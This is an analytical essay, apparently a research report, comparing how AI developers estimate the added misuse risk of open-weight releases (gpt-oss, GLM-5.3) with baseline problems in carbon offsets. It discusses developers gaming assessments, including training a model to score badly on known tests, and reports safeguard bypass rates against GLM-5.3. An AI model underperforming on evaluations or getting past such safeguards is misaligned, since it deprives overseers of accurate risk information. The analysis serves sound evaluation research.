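A developer that wanted to find little added risk would choose strong rivals, count closed models as if attackers could use them freely, try harder to draw out the rivals' capabilities than its own model's, pick tests on which all the models score alike, and wait for the latest competitor to be released before comparing. Several of these choices can also be correct, since attackers prefer strong models and a comparison that leaves out last week's release is out of date.

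OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, in which it fine-tuned its own model to be as dangerous as possible, is detailed enough to check each decision.

| Choice | What OpenAI did | Effect on the risk that gpt-oss seemed to add |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Used three leading open models in biology and none in cybersecurity | Lower in biology than with weaker rivals; unknown in cybersecurity |
| Open or closed | Also used o3, without its refusals in biology | Lower |
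| Effort | Fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open rivals | Higher |
| Tests | Included a new test on which gpt-oss did better than the open rivals | Higher |
| Date | Added two rivals that appeared during the study | Lower |

Comparing gpt-oss with leading rival models was reasonable, because a comparison with weak ones would have exaggerated what gpt-oss offered an attacker. But the closest rival varied from test to test. An attacker could switch between rivals, though a single model that does everything well is more convenient.

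In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used only one baseline, o3, a closed model that OpenAI could monitor and withdraw. They showed that gpt-oss was no better at hacking than o3, but they didn't measure whether it was better than the models people could already download.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, which was not available to the public, to represent what attackers could get from a closed model. Getting around the public version's refusals takes effort, may produce worse answers and can get an account blocked. Suppose o3 scores 60 without refusals, an attacker can get 45 from the public version, and gpt-oss scores 55 (these numbers are invented). Releasing gpt-oss then seems to add nothing because 55 is below 60, but it gives the attacker 10 points more than before. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how much worse real attackers would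 do than the version without refusals.

The same version of o3 was a fair comparison for OpenAI's other question, whether gpt-oss had reached High capability, because o3 was below that threshold and neither model was refusing requests. The issue hardly arose in cybersecurity, because the public o3 refused only 0.7% of the time and the researchers used it unmodified.

OpenAI also passed up a more flattering comparison with its own ChatGPT Agent, which it was already treating as High in biology. Against that baseline, gpt-oss might have seemed to add even less risk.

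The choice of how much effort to put into rival models worked most clearly against OpenAI. Its researchers lacked the capacity to give every rival the extra training that gpt-oss received. They partly made up for this by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. They also used tricks to get past the rivals' refusals on questions about biological threats. Equal treatment would still probably have narrowed any lead that gpt-oss had.

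The effort a developer puts into its own model matters just as much, and the developer may be tempted to do too little. OpenAI used its best in-house training methods on gpt-oss, but a determined attacker might still get more out of the model than OpenAI did.

OpenAI created the test on unpublished lab protocols for this study, and without that test's result the evidence for a low marginal risk would have looked stronger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of the models depends on which test is used.

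The paper combined the results in a way that was more favourable to OpenAI. By emphasising how gpt-oss did on most of the biology tests, it treats every test as equally important. Someone who thinks attackers mainly lack practical laboratory knowledge would give more weight to the test on unpublished protocols.

Adding Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to the baseline partway through the study made gpt-oss look safer, but it also brought the comparison closer to the models attackers could choose from when the weights came out.

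OpenAI's choices therefore pushed the results in different directions. In biology, the finding that gpt-oss added little beyond other open models is fairly robust, because the most important choice, about effort, made that finding harder to reach. The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence of marginal risk, because OpenAI treated a version of o3 that attackers couldn't use as if it were available to them.

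### Telling gaming from honest discretion

Gaming means making a choice because of its effect on the result, whereas honest discretion means choosing for some other reason when the rules allow several answers. One assessment rarely shows which happened. OpenAI had a good reason to add Kimi K2, but a developer that only wanted its own model's added risk to look small would have added it too.

Researchers faced the same difficulty with the factories. Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* quotes the view that an inquiry had found the potential for overproduction but could not conclude that any project had overproduced. According to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss said researchers could not prove fraud at the Russian plants and could only point to the facts.

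Researchers could still learn from the facts by comparing many plants and seeing what each did when its incentives changed. A few of the CDM plants ran sometimes above and sometimes below their limits, as one would expect if their operators were not aiming for those limits. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to follow one developer through several releases. If the developer kept changing its comparison set and each change made the new model look safer, chance would be a poor explanation. Another check is to compare the developer's risk assessment with its advertising. A company should not tell regulators that attackers could already download an equally good model if it tells customers that its model is far ahead of every open rival.

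Rules can also inflate baselines without any dishonesty. Cames and colleagues give an example from cookstove projects in Burundi, where the CDM approved a standard figure for towns of 1.5 tonnes per person a year of wood and other biomass that doesn't grow back. One project had used a more recent survey and arrived at 1.21 tonnes. If later developers may use either the standard figure or their own, they will choose whichever is higher, and the average baseline will be too high.

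### Fixing the comparison in advance

A developer could give up some of this discretion by pre-registering its assessment, which means publishing the plan before seeing any results. The plan would list the rival models, the tests, the training each model will get and how the scores will be combined. Readers would then notice if the developer dropped a test that hurt its case or added a rival model that helped it. The developer could still choose favourable tests and rivals at the start, since rivals' scores on many public tests are easy to look up.

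For gpt-oss, a fixed list might have made the result less accurate. If OpenAI had committed to its early comparison, mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, it would have left out two models that attackers could download by the time of the release. A plan could avoid this by fixing a rule for choosing models instead of a list, such as the three open models with the highest scores on a named test two weeks before release. The developer could also report the results for both the original and updated sets to show how much the new models changed the result.

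An outside body could go further and choose one set of models for every developer to compare against. Companies could then no longer pick the rival that suits them best, and their claims would be easier to compare. The Burundi example suggests that the set would have to be compulsory, because developers would otherwise use it only when it helped them. It would also need frequent revision. The CDM provisionally updated its standard baselines every three years, but a list of leading open models can be out of date within weeks.

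If the outside body published the tests too early, a developer could also train its model to do badly on them, much as refrigerant plants could raise their waste once they knew which years would count. Munnings and colleagues say the simplest solution for offsets is not to announce a scheme while operators can still manipulate the baseline. For AI, the outside body could publish its list of rivals but keep the test questions secret until the developer had finished training.

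The closest equivalent of the 1% benchmark would be a deliberately strict comparison. The assessor would test the new model after the most dangerous fine-tuning it could manage, but would test open rivals as people download them and count closed models only to the extent that attackers can use them. A release that added nothing by this measure would very probably add little in practice. But some harmless releases would fail, and gpt-oss would have failed on the unpublished protocols. Refrigerant factories could accept a harsh benchmark because a small share of the credits still paid for the incinerator, whereas a developer whose release fails might have to withhold the weights, and the public would lose a useful model.

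Even with a compulsory set, a developer that does its own testing controls how hard it tries to bring out its model's abilities. The rules can specify a computing budget and a number of attempts, but a team could meet both requirements and still get a low score by training on poor data or giving the model poorly designed tools.

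## How anyone can know what would have happened

A developer who chooses the tests and the rival models in advance has less room to game the result, but even an honest assessor has to estimate what would happen without the release. Offset schemes usually forecast what would happen without the credits. Researchers later checked many of these forecasts against comparable cases that earned no credits, such as a wind farm built anyway or a forest outside any project.

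### Wind farms that went ahead without credits

To show that a wind farm was additional, a developer in the CDM usually relied on an investment test, like the one in Ruan and colleagues' simulation. The farm's yearly return had to be below a benchmark without income from credits and above it with that income. If the benchmark is 12%, a farm that would return 11% without credits and 13% with them passes.

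If the farm would return 12.5% on its own, the developer can bring the predicted return down to 11% by forecasting a little less wind. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) report in *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?* that applications often relied on subjective arguments or left out the data behind the calculation. Even when developers supplied the data, officials could not verify the result.

Calel and colleagues therefore looked for Indian wind farms that had credits and were plainly better investments than farms built without them, instead of trying to estimate anyone's returns. A farm qualified if a farm built without credits in the same state and year was no larger, no windier and no closer to the electricity grid. State governments set the price of wind power, so both farms would have earned the same amount per unit of electricity.

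One pair is in Gujarat. In 2011 a developer with CDM support completed a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi. That same year, another developer completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits at Surajbari, ten miles away. The Surajbari site was three miles farther from the nearest substation, and the wind there would yield about 5% less power per megawatt. If Surajbari was worth building without credits, Jangi almost certainly was too.

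The data covered 1,346 wind farms, of which 476 had registered for credits. For 257 of these, Calel and colleagues found an inferior farm that was built without credits. Those 257 farms accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power, or about 27 million tonnes. The share of credits that went to farms that would have been built anyway could be higher, since a farm with no inferior counterpart might also have been built without credits.

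They then compared the CDM's choice of farms with random selection and found that the CDM had done worse. They simulated 100,000 lotteries, each handing out the same number of registrations every year as the CDM. In almost all of them, the farms that would very likely have gone ahead anyway received fewer credits than they did from the CDM.

The estimate of about half depends heavily on the assumption that larger wind farms are more profitable. When Calel and colleagues compared only farms of nearly equal size, the share of registered farms with an inferior counterpart fell from 54% to 10%. When they compared only farms in the same village and year, it fell to 13%. Part of each drop occurs because stricter matching leaves many farms with nothing to compare them to. There are also good reasons to think larger farms are more profitable. For example, planning costs are much the same for a large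 farm as for a small one.

A separate check supports the method. The researchers could find no wind farm matching about 200 approved applications, perhaps because the projects were unprofitable even with credits. If the method often misclassified weak projects as strong, many of these would have looked like safe investments too, but only 6.8% did.

Some of the other registered farms could in principle have made up for the false credits, for instance by showing competitors that wind power worked. But they would have had to cut 2.12 tonnes for every credit they received. Calel and colleagues calculate that this would make them responsible for half of all the Indian wind capacity built without credits, which is hard to believe. The problem may outlast the CDM. VoxDev, a site for research on economic development, reports that newer schemes in China and India allow offsets under similar rules.

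### Why the wrong projects enrol

A scheme can do worse than a lottery because of adverse selection, in which the people who need a payment least are the most eager to apply for it. Applying to the CDM was expensive, and a developer with a doubtful project might pay for the application and still be unable to build. A developer who was going to build a wind farm anyway could count on having one to claim credits for.

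Calel and colleagues list adverse selection as only one possible explanation for the Indian result, and put more weight on the role of officials. India's government wanted projects that contributed most to its development goals, which favoured large wind farms in good locations, and the CDM's board had limited means to vet and reject the projects governments submitted.

Adverse selection is easier to see with forests. Suppose a scheme offers $20 a year for each hectare that an owner leaves standing. One owner could earn $50 a hectare by clearing the land for cattle, so he refuses. Another owns forest so remote that nobody would farm it, so she signs up. The scheme has paid to protect forest that was in no danger. If it also assumes that she would have cleared her land at the region's average rate, it will issue credits for preventing clearing that was never going to happen.

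### Forecasts of deforestation

Forest protection projects are often called REDD+ projects, after the United Nations term for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Under Verra's older rules, a developer chose a reference area, usually near the project, and measured how fast people had cleared it in the past. The developer then projected that history forward with an average or a statistical model and used the forecast as the baseline for the project's forest.

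These baselines usually stayed fixed for ten years, although a lot can change in that time. A 2020 study led by Thales West examined projects in the Brazilian Amazon whose developers had relied on clearing rates from before 2004. The government then cracked down on deforestation, which fell sharply until 2012. Projects could therefore claim credits for a decline that the government had probably caused.

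West and his co-authors replaced the forecasts with synthetic controls, which are weighted mixtures of unprotected places whose past resembles that of the project. Suppose a project's forest lost 0.2% of its area each year before the project began, while one unprotected site lost 0.1% and another lost 0.4%. A mixture that counts the first site twice and the second once also lost 0.2%. Researchers track the mixture's losses after the project starts to estimate what the project's forest would have lost without protection. If beef prices rise or a government stops enforcing its laws, clearing should change in both the mixture and the project's forest. A forecast made years earlier could not have accounted for those events.

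In the Brazilian study, West and his co-authors built the mixtures from privately held land outside the projects. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues extended the approach to 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. They drew candidate sites from across each country and chose ones that had faced similar pressure from clearing nearby. They also checked whether each mixture had tracked its project before the start date, and dropped sites where the match was poor.

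Of the 26 project sites that remained, only six showed some evidence of less deforestation than their comparison areas. Eighteen projects had published enough figures for West and colleagues to recalculate their credits. Those projects had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020, and the researchers judged 5.5 million of them, or 6.2%, to be real. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits from the same projects to offset emissions, almost three times the 5.5 million.

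### The rebuttal

Verra, the certifier, rejected the findings. Its paper *A non dogmatic critique of West et al 2023* argued that synthetic controls were just another way of setting a baseline and were not inherently better than the methods the projects had used. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed criticism in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, and wanted the study retracted or heavily revised. One of them belonged to a Verra advisory group, but their objections are specific enough to judge on their merits.

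They objected first to the satellite maps. West and colleagues had used Global Forest Change, a worldwide dataset that misses some real clearing and wrongly marks some intact forest as cleared. If the errors are equally common in the project and its comparison area, then:

*measured difference = true difference × (share of clearing detected − share of intact forest marked as cleared)*

For wet tropical forest, the dataset's creators put these shares at 83% and 0.2%, so a comparison would miss about 17% of a project's real benefit. For drier parts of Africa, another study put them at 19% and 8%, so a comparison would miss 89% of the benefit. This is a serious objection to the results for Tanzania and Zambia, but in wet forests correcting the error would raise the estimated benefit by only about a fifth.

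Mitchard and colleagues also found that some of the comparison land was very different from the project land. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protected dense rainforest that a logging company had the right to cut. Three of its four comparison sites were mostly savanna, the fourth was over 600 kilometres away, and none was in a logging concession. The critics also applied stricter tests of whether the mixtures had tracked the projects beforehand, and 24 of 30 mixtures failed at least one test.

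Small adjustments to the method could also change the results. Removing one step in the selection of comparison sites reversed the result for seven projects. A Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its comparison area to 2,500 hectares more. It would be unwise to judge any single project by such an estimate.

Finally, Mitchard and colleagues identified two errors in the study's arithmetic. It had compared real benefits with the credits that projects forecast, rather than the smaller number they issued, and had used the wrong figures to convert hectares into tonnes. Correcting both errors raised the share of real credits from 6.1% in the published version to 9.8%. That is a large proportional increase, but about nine credits in ten still had no real emissions cut behind them.

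### A more favourable result

Mitchard and colleagues suggested matching small patches of forest instead of whole sites. Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, had already done this for 40 projects in nine countries. They divided satellite images into squares about 30 metres across and paired squares inside each project with squares outside it that were in the same country and type of forest, and had similar elevation, slope, distance from towns and distance from recent clearing. In the first five years, deforestation was 47% lower inside the projects than in the matched squares. They also found little sign that clearing had moved to the surrounding ten kilometres.

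This is consistent with West's verdict, because a project can halve deforestation and still issue far too many credits. For example, a forest might cover 100,000 hectares (these figures are also invented).

| | Hectares cleared each year |
|---|---|
| Forecast without the project | 2,000 |
| Matched land outside the project | 400 |
| Land inside the project | 200 |
| Reduction the project claims | 1,800 |
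| Reduction according to the matched land | 200 |

The project has halved deforestation but claimed nine times the reduction it achieved. West and colleagues made the same point about the real figures. Deforestation averaged about 0.2% a year inside the projects and 0.4% on matched land, a much smaller difference than the projects had claimed. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues also described the reductions as small in absolute terms, though larger where deforestation was common.

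### Later replies to the critics

*The REDD controversy*, by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, defended West's method. The firm argued that a mixture of distant sites whose deforestation has followed the same path as the project's can be a useful guide, even if the places look different. That is reasonable when the match has lasted for many years and through changes in the economy, but less convincing when a rainforest concession and a savanna both happened to lose very little forest.

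More useful replies came from researchers who tested the objections with new data. Swinfield and colleagues, including West, compared a European set of worldwide satellite maps with the measurements that 36 projects had reported for their own land. If worldwide maps generally missed clearing that the projects' maps recorded, they should have shown less of it. They showed more, with a median of 0.26% a year against the projects' 0.17%. West used a different dataset in 2023, so the satellite objection could still apply there. But it can't easily explain why studies based on the European maps also found too many credits.

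The projects' reference areas were also poor matches. One Peruvian project compared itself with land just outside its boundary, but the average journey to the project's forest took 25.5 hours, compared with 13.8 hours to the reference area. People had also already cleared more of the reference area. Across the 17 projects with usable maps, the reference areas were generally easier to reach and had less forest left. Swinfield and colleagues attributed still more of the excess to the models that projected future clearing, although they could not determine exactly how much each cause contributed.

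Another objection is that satellite images don't show every threat to a forest. A landowner may start a project because they know that a palm oil company is about to buy the valley. Matched land would then be safer than the project's forest, and the comparison would underestimate the project's benefit. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, asked how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting. Statisticians had used similar reasoning when R. A. Fisher suggested that a shared genetic tendency might explain both smoking and lung cancer. They showed that such a tendency would have to be about nine times as common among smokers to account for the difference in cancer risk.

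For forests, the researchers judged how strong a hidden factor would have to be by comparing it with travel time to the nearest town, the strongest influence they could measure. Of 23 projects with published claims, five had claimed less than the researchers' estimate. A hidden factor as strong as travel time would make five more claims consistent with the estimates. Even one three times as strong would leave six projects with inflated claims. Hidden factors may well justify some projects' claims, but they are unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

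The main comparisons now look like this:

| Study | Projects | Comparison | Share of claims upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues (2023) | 18 with enough published figures | Mixtures of whole sites | 6% of forecast credits |
| Tang and colleagues (2025) | 52 evaluated | Mixtures of whole sites | 13% of credits |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues (2026) | 23 with published claims | Small plots matched individually | 26% of the deforestation supposedly avoided |
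| Swinfield and colleagues (2026) | 44 | Six evaluations combined | 9% of the deforestation supposedly avoided |

The second row comes from *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), and the share comes from Eos' *REDD results and realities*. The rows overlap because Swinfield and colleagues drew on the other studies. Some of the differences come from which projects were studied. A few very large projects lower Swinfield and colleagues' figure; the average project in their sample had claimed about four times what it achieved.

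Fernández Salguero (2025), in *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments*, judged that forest studies of this kind have a moderate to serious risk of bias, but still concluded with high certainty that most voluntary credits do not represent real cuts. Those judgements are compatible because a biased study can still show that credits overstate cuts when the overstatement is much larger than the study's error.

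### Baselines for whole regions

Certifiers are replacing the old forecasts with baselines for a whole country or province. Under Verra's new method, and a similar one called ART TREES, an independent data provider calculates the region's average deforestation rate over the past five or six years. The developer no longer chooses the reference area, and the provider gains nothing from a high figure. Verra has also shortened each baseline's term from ten years to six, according to Calyx Global.

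A regional baseline can also account better for government policy. If a new law reduces clearing everywhere, officials can see the decline in the regional figures and avoid crediting it to one private project. West and colleagues recommended regional baselines partly for this reason.

But the new baselines are still forecasts. Swinfield and colleagues cite evidence that later deforestation in regions without such schemes has differed from the forecast by as much as 100%. Forecasts that are too high and too low might roughly cancel out if regions joined at random, but governments don't join at random. A province that expects deforestation to fall anyway has the most to gain from a baseline set from its recent past, so adverse selection can return at a larger scale.

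The selection problem can also return within a region if every project receives the regional average, because owners of remote forest will be the first to apply. Verra's new method can give projects different baselines using a map of where clearing is likely. This helps with selection, but Swinfield and colleagues point out that it brings back the spatial forecasting that led to exaggerated claims in the past.

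### What an AI release could be compared with

Researchers can estimate what would have happened without a forest project by watching other forests that were left unprotected. After an open-weight release, there is no similar group of attackers who lack the model, because almost anyone can get it. Anyone with an internet connection can download it, and people without one can get a copy from a friend.

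Researchers could still make partial comparisons for common abuses. Suppose a new open model writes convincing Polish but poor Hungarian. If scams in Polish rose sharply after its release while scams in Hungarian did not, the model would be a plausible cause. A researcher would have to check that scams in the two languages had followed similar trends beforehand, as West and colleagues did with forests, and that no other model had appeared at the same time. New models come out so often that this last condition would be hard to meet. The approach would not work for rare catastrophes.

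Calel and colleagues' method may transfer better, because it doesn't require estimating the absolute payoff. They looked for a wind farm that had gone ahead without help and was worse in every important respect than the one being assessed. Finding one showed that the assessed farm would very likely have gone ahead without help too. An assessor could look for an existing open model that is at least as good as the new one on every dangerous task, no more expensive to run and no harder to fine-tune. If such a model exists, attackers gain little from the release, whatever the total risk is.

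This test is hard to pass, and gpt-oss would have failed it because it led on the unpublished protocols. Leaving a characteristic out of the comparison could also mislead the assessor, as with the wind farms. A model that does no better on any test might still attract more attackers because its instructions are clearer.

### Trials with people

The most direct way to create a comparison group is to recruit one, as researchers do in a randomised uplift trial. They randomly assign participants to do the same task with either an AI model or a stated alternative, usually the internet. Because chance decides who gets the model, the groups should be similar in skill and motivation. This avoids the selection problem in forest studies, where owners choose whether to enrol.

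Such trials can correct people's impressions of what a tool does for them. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, even though they had worked both with and without it within weeks. When METR ran a follow-up with newer tools, many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Randomisation cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial, so the follow-up probably underestimated the benefit.

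The trials most relevant to catastrophic misuse concern biology. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a controlled trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan related to biological weapons. Each group had about eight to ten members. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 63%. The versions of Claude in the trial had no safeguards.

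The Opus 4 group scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet group but only 1.5 times as high as the Sonnet group. If Sonnet 4 had already been available for download, the second comparison would have been the relevant one for judging what releasing Opus 4 would add. Most trials use only an internet group for comparison, so they measure uplift against something close to a pre-AI baseline and cannot test the claim that attackers already have an equivalent model.

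*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a larger trial, run in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. The tasks together modelled a demanding laboratory procedure. About 5.2% of the group with models completed the core of it, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a modest disadvantage to more than a doubling.

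The effect was much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked through eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that in 2025 models helped people much more with answering questions than with handling materials. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, so a more practised user could probably have scored higher with their help.

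All of these trials measure how well one person, or a group of similar people, performs with a particular model over a limited time. The harm from a release also depends on how many people try:

*expected number of successful attacks = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds*

If 100 people would attempt an attack without a new model, each with a 1% chance of success, we would expect one success. A trial might correctly find that the model raises each person's chance to 1.4%, which would raise the expected number to 1.4. But if a free model that nobody can monitor also encourages another 100 people to try, the expected number becomes 2.8. The trial would have measured only 0.4 of the total increase of 1.8, because its organisers decided how many people took part.

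Volunteers may also differ from attackers. Someone paid to spend eight weeks in a laboratory can stop when the work becomes frustrating, while a committed attacker may continue for years, hire help or make many attempts. But volunteers have a working laboratory and no police to avoid, so a trial could overstate how easily an attacker would succeed.

Comparing two models is harder than comparing a model with the internet, because the difference is likely to be smaller. If 6% of people succeed with the best existing open model and 9% with a new one, researchers would need roughly 1,200 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. A laboratory trial of that size would be extremely expensive, and newer models would probably replace both before it finished.

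A trial's result also goes out of date after the weights are released, because people can fine-tune the model, connect it to better software or learn to prompt it better. A developer could repeat a small trial every six months with the original weights and the best tools available at the time. If uplift had grown, the developer could warn suppliers of laboratory materials to tighten their checks and consider the result when deciding about its next release.

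## Whether someone else would release an equivalent model

A trial can measure how much a new model helps the people who use it, but not what other developers would have done. A release gives attackers one extra week of access if a rival would have published an equally capable model a week later, but three extra years if no rival would have done so for three years. Offset projects raise a similar question, because saving one forest achieves little if loggers cut down another instead.

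### When one supplier holds back

Even if loggers don't move to a neighbouring forest, sawmills still need timber. With less of it for sale, the price rises slightly, and a landowner in another country who was undecided about logging goes ahead. Economists call this market leakage, and nobody can detect it by comparing a project with the land next door.

Its size depends on how other suppliers and buyers react to the higher price:

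*share replaced = extra supply from others ÷ (extra supply from others + fall in demand)*

Suppose a project takes 100 tonnes of timber off the market. For every dollar the price rises, other landowners sell 3 tonnes more and buyers buy 1 tonne less. The price therefore rises by $25, with other landowners supplying 75 of the missing tonnes and buyers going without the other 25. Other landowners would replace the full 100 tonnes only if buyers wanted just as much timber at a higher price, or if those landowners could supply it all without the price rising.

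Offset programmes usually apply a standard deduction for these reactions instead of estimating them for each project. One of the CDM's cookstove methods let developers deduct a flat 5% for leakage instead of surveying households. California's forest programme assumes that when a project reduces logging, other landowners replace 20% of the timber. Barbara Haya, who studies offsets at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2019 that the true share was probably nearer 80%. There is some historical evidence for her figure. The US government sharply reduced logging on its land in the Pacific Northwest around 1990, and in 2004 the economists David Wear and Brian Murray estimated that other North American producers had replaced about 84% of the lost timber. If the true share is 80% and a programme deducts 20%, it credits four times the real reduction in logging.

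Globus-Harris and Karney show that even a good estimate for the timber or power market would miss some effects. In their model, payments for clean energy draw capital away from other parts of the economy, including the production of consumer goods. What happens to fossil fuel then depends on how easily energy companies can replace it with clean energy:

*growth of clean energy − growth of fossil energy = ease of substitution × rise in the price of fossil energy relative to clean energy*

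If companies can easily swap fossil fuel for clean energy, clean energy grows at the expense of fossil fuel. If they can't swap them at all, both grow at the same rate, so paying for more wind power would also mean burning more gas. That is an extreme case, but a grid that needs gas plants for windless days partly resembles it.

An offset seller gains by assuming that others will replace very little of what the project holds back, while someone who wants to keep supplying a harmful product gains by assuming that others would replace all of it. The US Bureau of Land Management assumed full replacement when it approved four coal leases in Wyoming, covering about two billion tons. The mines that wanted the coal already produced roughly a fifth of the country's supply. The bureau concluded that refusing the leases would not appreciably change national emissions, because power plants would burn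 the same amount of coal from elsewhere.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected this reasoning because the bureau had offered no data to support it. The court also found it irrational, since it implied that removing so much cheap coal would not raise the price, or that a higher price would not push power companies even slightly towards other fuels. The court ordered the bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force. It did not deny that other mines would replace some of the coal, and it might have accepted a well-supported estimate that they would replace 90%. Such a challenge would be harder to win today, because in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews.

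A developer who says that attackers would get an equivalent model anyway is making the same assumption as the bureau, though it is more plausible for software than for coal. A mine can't sell the same ton twice, so replacing a closed mine's output takes many small increases elsewhere, each a little more expensive. A single set of published weights can supply every attacker. If a developer withholds a model, attackers have no substitute until an equivalent one is available, but that one model may then replace nearly all of what was withheld. The developer's claim therefore depends mainly on how soon an equivalent model would become available.

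### What it takes for attackers to switch

Williams and colleagues, in their review for GovAI, say that a rival's published equivalent completely replaces a withheld model only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from having both.

Professional criminals would probably know about an equivalent model, since they can read technology news. A teenager with a grudge may know only the model that a friend or someone on an online forum recommends. A famous company's release could reach many such people, even if an obscure laboratory had published an equally capable model a month earlier.

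Switching to another open-weight model can be expensive even when the download is free, because attackers still need computing power to run it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of long attempts to break into a simulated company network. At advertised prices, one attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was worse at the task, but a release that matched an existing model's ability at a fortieth of the price would clearly help attackers, who could make about 40 times as many attempts on the same budget.

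It is easy to overlook the risk that attackers will combine a new model with existing ones. Suppose an attack has two steps, and both have to succeed. One open model succeeds at the first step 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, and another has the opposite strengths. Each model alone completes the attack 16% of the time, so a developer who tests them on whole attacks would find them equal and conclude that publishing the second adds no risk. An attacker who uses the better model for each step succeeds 64% of the time. An attacker could also use a strong closed model for the harmless-looking parts of a task and an open one only for the parts that the closed model refuses.

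### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a useful test of the argument, because several outside groups examined both it and the model before it.

Z.ai published that earlier model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. It was still well behind the best closed models. It solved 39% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 66% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 70%. CAISI had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards for this comparison, so an ordinary attacker would have got less help from them than the scores suggest.

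GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it, without stating a harmful purpose, to build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

A month later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, scoring 32% against 24% on one test. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. No one was defending the simulated network, so these models might not do as well against a real company.

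Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai said the model was so capable that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls.

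*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying a delay to an open release on safety grounds. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is contained in the weights, and fine-tuning can reverse it.

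Z.ai published the weights in late August under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the release by publicly warning about open models whose hacking skills are close to the best available.

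Four groups then reported on the model. Most of the results below come from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), and the last comes from *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), published by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

| Tester | Result for GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September | Most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far | About four months behind leading US models |
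| Anthropic, September | Working attacks in 12% of attempts | 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model |
| Irregular, a security research firm, October | Completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once | 9 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a separate and not identical test |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | Ability to develop attack code | More than double that of Z.ai's previous model |

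Anthropic drew the most alarming conclusion, that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though defenders could benefit too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

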